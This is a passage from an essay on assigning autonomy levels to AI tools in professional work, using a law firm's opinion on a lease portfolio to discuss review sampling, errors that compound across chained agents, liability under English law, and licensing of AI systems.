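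TCS has a commercial interest in its conclusions. It finds the most near-term value at level 3 and says firms need a shared "operating system" to coordinate their agents, a product it describes in an earlier paper. It recommends no agent for some tasks, such as loading the client's ledger balances, which counts in its favour. But it calls the placements illustrative and gives no error rates to support them. Its lease-review agent is supposed to pass "significant or finely balanced" judgements to the auditor, which works only if the agent can identify them.

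*Soei* (2026) proposes a stricter scheme for AI agents that write software, with evidence requirements that must be met at each level. An agent may hand back work without step-by-step approval only if the system has verified or flagged every claim in it. A person then reviews only the unverified and contested claims. Where agents build on one another's work, the system must keep a traceable record of every hand-off. An agent automatically loses its level if its measured performance falls below a threshold, for example after a model upgrade. Law firms could copy the evidence requirements and automatic demotion, though a lease summary is harder to verify than software, which a programmer can run to see whether it works.

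Professional bodies do not appear to have published a list of tasks that states how much autonomy an AI tool can have in each. RICS asks whether an output has a material impact on the service, the FRC examines two tools, and the SRA approved one firm but prohibited one task. All three sensibly consider the task, but until a professional body publishes a list, firms will take theirs from vendors or write their own.

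### The lease opinion, task by task

Applied to the sale of 2,000 leases, the table might give the following.

| Task | Level | Check before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting dates and rents | 5 | Compare the entries with the leases that lawyers read for other reasons, and the total with the seller's rent accounts |
| Flagging unusual clauses | 3 | Read the 200 leases with the highest rents, a random 300 of the rest, and any lease on which a second tool disagrees |
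| Judging enforceability | 1 | A lawyer decides each point and looks up every case the tool cites |
| Drafting | 2 | A lawyer writes the conclusions and traces the tool's sentences back to the leases |
| Signing | None | The partner decides whether the evidence supports the opinion |

The citation check is a legal duty in England. The rest are proposals.

Rents can go to level 5 because they are easy to test and to check against the seller's accounts. Unusual clauses stay at level 3 because the partner has to define "unusual", and questions about the definition will keep coming up as new wording appears.

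Enforceability is even harder to judge. A previous landlord may have signed a side letter promising a tenant that the rent would never rise. Whether that letter binds the buyer depends on its wording, the law and perhaps facts outside the file. The firm will see few such letters, so it cannot measure the tool's accuracy on them, and a lawyer will have time to consider each one properly.

Reading 500 leases takes 250 hours, and reviewing the disagreements between the two tools takes a few dozen more. Even if lawyers find nothing wrong in the random 300, about 16 of the 1,800 leases outside the top 200 could still contain a missed right, so the partner can sign only the narrower statement of what the firm read and found.

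The opinion therefore mixes four levels, and its reliability depends on how the tasks affect one another. Suppose the tool flags 84% of unusual rights, lawyers judge 99% of the flagged ones correctly, and the draft reports 99.5% of those accurately. Before anyone reads the unflagged leases, about 83% of the unusual rights reach the opinion in correct form. Flagging 95% of them would raise that to 94%, while perfect judgement and drafting would raise it only to 84%.

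The partner could spend a week polishing the draft and barely improve the opinion. The weakest check limits how reliable the opinion is if the conclusion depends on the step it covers and no later step would expose a mistake there. The check on individual rents is light, but the seller's accounts would reveal a large error. Nobody checks the spelling of tenants' names very carefully either, but the bank's loan doesn't depend on it.

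### More output than anyone can read

If there were 200,000 leases instead of 2,000, reading them all in full would take 100,000 hours, or about a year for 60 people. Full checking would therefore make it impossible to sign within any normal deadline, while system approval would let the partner sign the next day.

Proportionate review is more useful. A random sample of 300 leases with no errors still puts an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate, but 1% of 200,000 leases is 2,000. The partner couldn't sign a statement about every lease, but could sign one about the total rent if the errors are small and don't mostly overstate or mostly understate it.

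The signer can then list only the checks they did and what they found, without giving an overall opinion, as accountants already do in reports on agreed-upon procedures. A law firm could do the same for a huge portfolio. The bank would get less assurance than it wanted, but it would know what the firm had checked and found.

### A clerical step that decides the conclusion

The tool has to pick out the leases before it reads them, and a mistake at that step can make the opinion wrong even if the tool reads every lease perfectly and the lawyers check every lease in full. Suppose the seller hands over 2,140 files, and the tool keeps 2,000 and sets aside 140 as correspondence. If the side letters are among the 140, no later step will find them. Yet few partners would ask to review the sorting, which looks like a job for level 5.

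A firm that assigned levels by how difficult or senior a task seems would assign this task the wrong level. As a remedy, a trainee can look through all 140 files in about 12 hours, at five minutes each. The lawyers in the MSL case sampled discarded documents to guard against the same danger.

### A chain that nobody watched

The middle steps of a long process are harder to check. An extraction tool records that a tenant may leave in 2029 if the landlord has not rebuilt the car park. A summarising tool shortens this to "conditional break, 2029". A third tool rates the clause low-risk because the condition is within the landlord's control, and a drafting tool leaves out low-risk clauses. Each step is defensible, but the bank is never told that the tenant may leave if the car park is not rebuilt.

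FRC guidance warns that information can become distorted as it passes between components, even if each one works as it should. Small losses also add up. If each of five steps preserves 99% of the important facts, and the losses are unrelated, about 95% survive all five. A partner who approves only the finished draft is nominally an approver, but the system ran the intermediate steps at level 5.

The FRC suggests removing unnecessary steps, adding reviews between the remaining ones, recording the goal and the main intermediate results, and testing the final output against the original goal. Someone would have to check that record to find where the car park disappeared. The firm could pick 40 leases at random and follow each one through every step to the opinion. Tracing the opinion's sentences back to the leases would miss the car park, because the opinion doesn't mention it.

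Tools that work together also need to be tested together. Members of the Bank of England's consortium recommended testing both the whole system and its parts, because vendors can update the models independently. An improvement to the summariser could easily make the drafting tool worse if the new, shorter summaries leave out wording the drafting tool relied on.

### A professional's opinion or a product

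If the tool does everything at level 5 and the partner signs the result without reading it, the bank receives a document that looks like a legal opinion, but no lawyer has formed an opinion about the leases.

Valuers have faced competition for years from automated valuation models, which estimate a home's value from data on other sales. In an older study, Downie, a valuer turned academic, described how these models were increasingly competing with professional valuations for mortgages, and noted that American lenders already used them. Lenders could buy the estimates as a product, so the models could be useful without being treated as valuers.

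RICS's *AI or Automated Valuation Model* (2025) quotes the RICS global valuation standards, under which a model's output complies only if a valuer has applied professional judgement to it. According to the Australian Property Institute's *IVSC Perspectives Paper*, a fully automated home valuation does not meet international standards, partly because no valuer took part in creating the model or producing the output. That reason leaves some doubt about whether a valuation would comply if a valuer helped to build the model but never saw the result, though the RICS wording would exclude it.

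The same distinction applies in other professions. A conclusion is a professional's opinion if a professional has judged that the evidence supports it. That judgement can rest partly on tests, as a doctor's diagnosis can rest partly on a blood test. A partner who has tested the lease tool thoroughly can give a professional opinion that its rent table is accurate to within 1%. The bank should be able to see that this is an opinion about the tool's output, not one formed by reading the leases.

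If nobody has made such a judgement, the signature only guarantees that the partner will pay if the document is wrong, much as an insurer would. Some banks might accept that, but they should compare the firm's price and ability to pay with an insurer's.

### Who pays when the opinion is wrong

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, published its final statement on liability for harm caused by AI. According to Freshfields (2026), the statement concludes that existing English law can generally deal with such harm. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law*, written about the earlier draft, explains that because an AI system is not a legal person, liability has to fall on somebody else.

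At present that is more likely to be the signer than the tool's maker. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* expects contracts to settle most questions, with negligence as the main alternative where no contract does. The bank may have no contract with the vendor. Mills & Reeve add that strict liability for defective products, which requires no proof of fault, probably won't reach most professional AI tools, because English law confines it to tangible goods. And developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not foresee, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*

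There is a good case for holding vendors responsible for more of their tools' errors. A vendor can fix an error for every customer at once, while each law firm sees only its own cases. The vendor can also set the tool to stop and ask more often. If it bears none of the cost of a missed clause, it has less reason to do either.

But a vendor can't know that a firm will take a tool tested on English shop leases and use it for Scottish warehouses. Firms might also check less if they expected someone else to pay. A reasonable division of responsibility would leave the signer liable to the bank, and have the vendor compensate the firm if the tool performs worse than promised on a stated task or if the vendor changes it without notice. Surveyors' firms already have to ask suppliers in writing about the type and extent of their liability. In a negligence claim, a vendor could still argue that the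 firm should have checked the output. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* notes that the taskforce accepts contributory negligence (the claimant's own carelessness) as a partial defence.

Negligence law also affects how much review is enough. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says the Bolam test still applies to claims against clinicians. Under that test, a professional is generally not negligent if a responsible body of colleagues would have accepted what they did. If a whole profession comes to rely on light review, it starts to look responsible. Courts can reject a common practice that has no logical basis, but they need evidence of how many errors the practice lets through.

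Legal IT Insider reports the taskforce's view that professionals may also be liable for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have used it. A firm may one day have to defend relying on tired trainees to find break clauses when a tested tool would find more. The need for full checking is therefore a weaker reason to avoid AI, but full checking is still a valid way to review its output.

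### Licensing the system

A licence for the AI system itself might seem to fill the gap at level 5. An independent body could test a tool once for thousands of small firms that lack the staff to test it themselves. It could also warn every user when one of them found a serious fault. Feng and colleagues have proposed autonomy certificates that would serve part of this purpose, and Utah is considering a kind of residency for medical AI.

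Besides recording an exam result, however, a professional licence gives its holder a reason to be careful when nobody is checking, because losing it can mean losing their livelihood. The threat of suspending a tool's licence would give only the company behind it such a reason. The tool's licence would also cover only the version tested. Signers might check a licensed tool's work less carefully, which would offset some of the safety the licence added.

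The SRA avoided these problems by authorising Garfield as a law firm. Named solicitors answer for all of the system's outputs, and the firm must carry insurance. This makes people and a company that can pay responsible, but it gives clients no information about the software's accuracy. A separate certificate for each stated task, with published error rates and an expiry date, could provide it.

Such a certificate would be evidence for permitting a level, but the signer would still have to judge whether it applied to the case. If no professional will make that judgement, the maker should sell the result as a product under its own name, carry insurance, and accept liability to the people it invites to rely on it. The bank could then buy a lease table from a software company for less, knowing that no lawyer had looked for the side letters.
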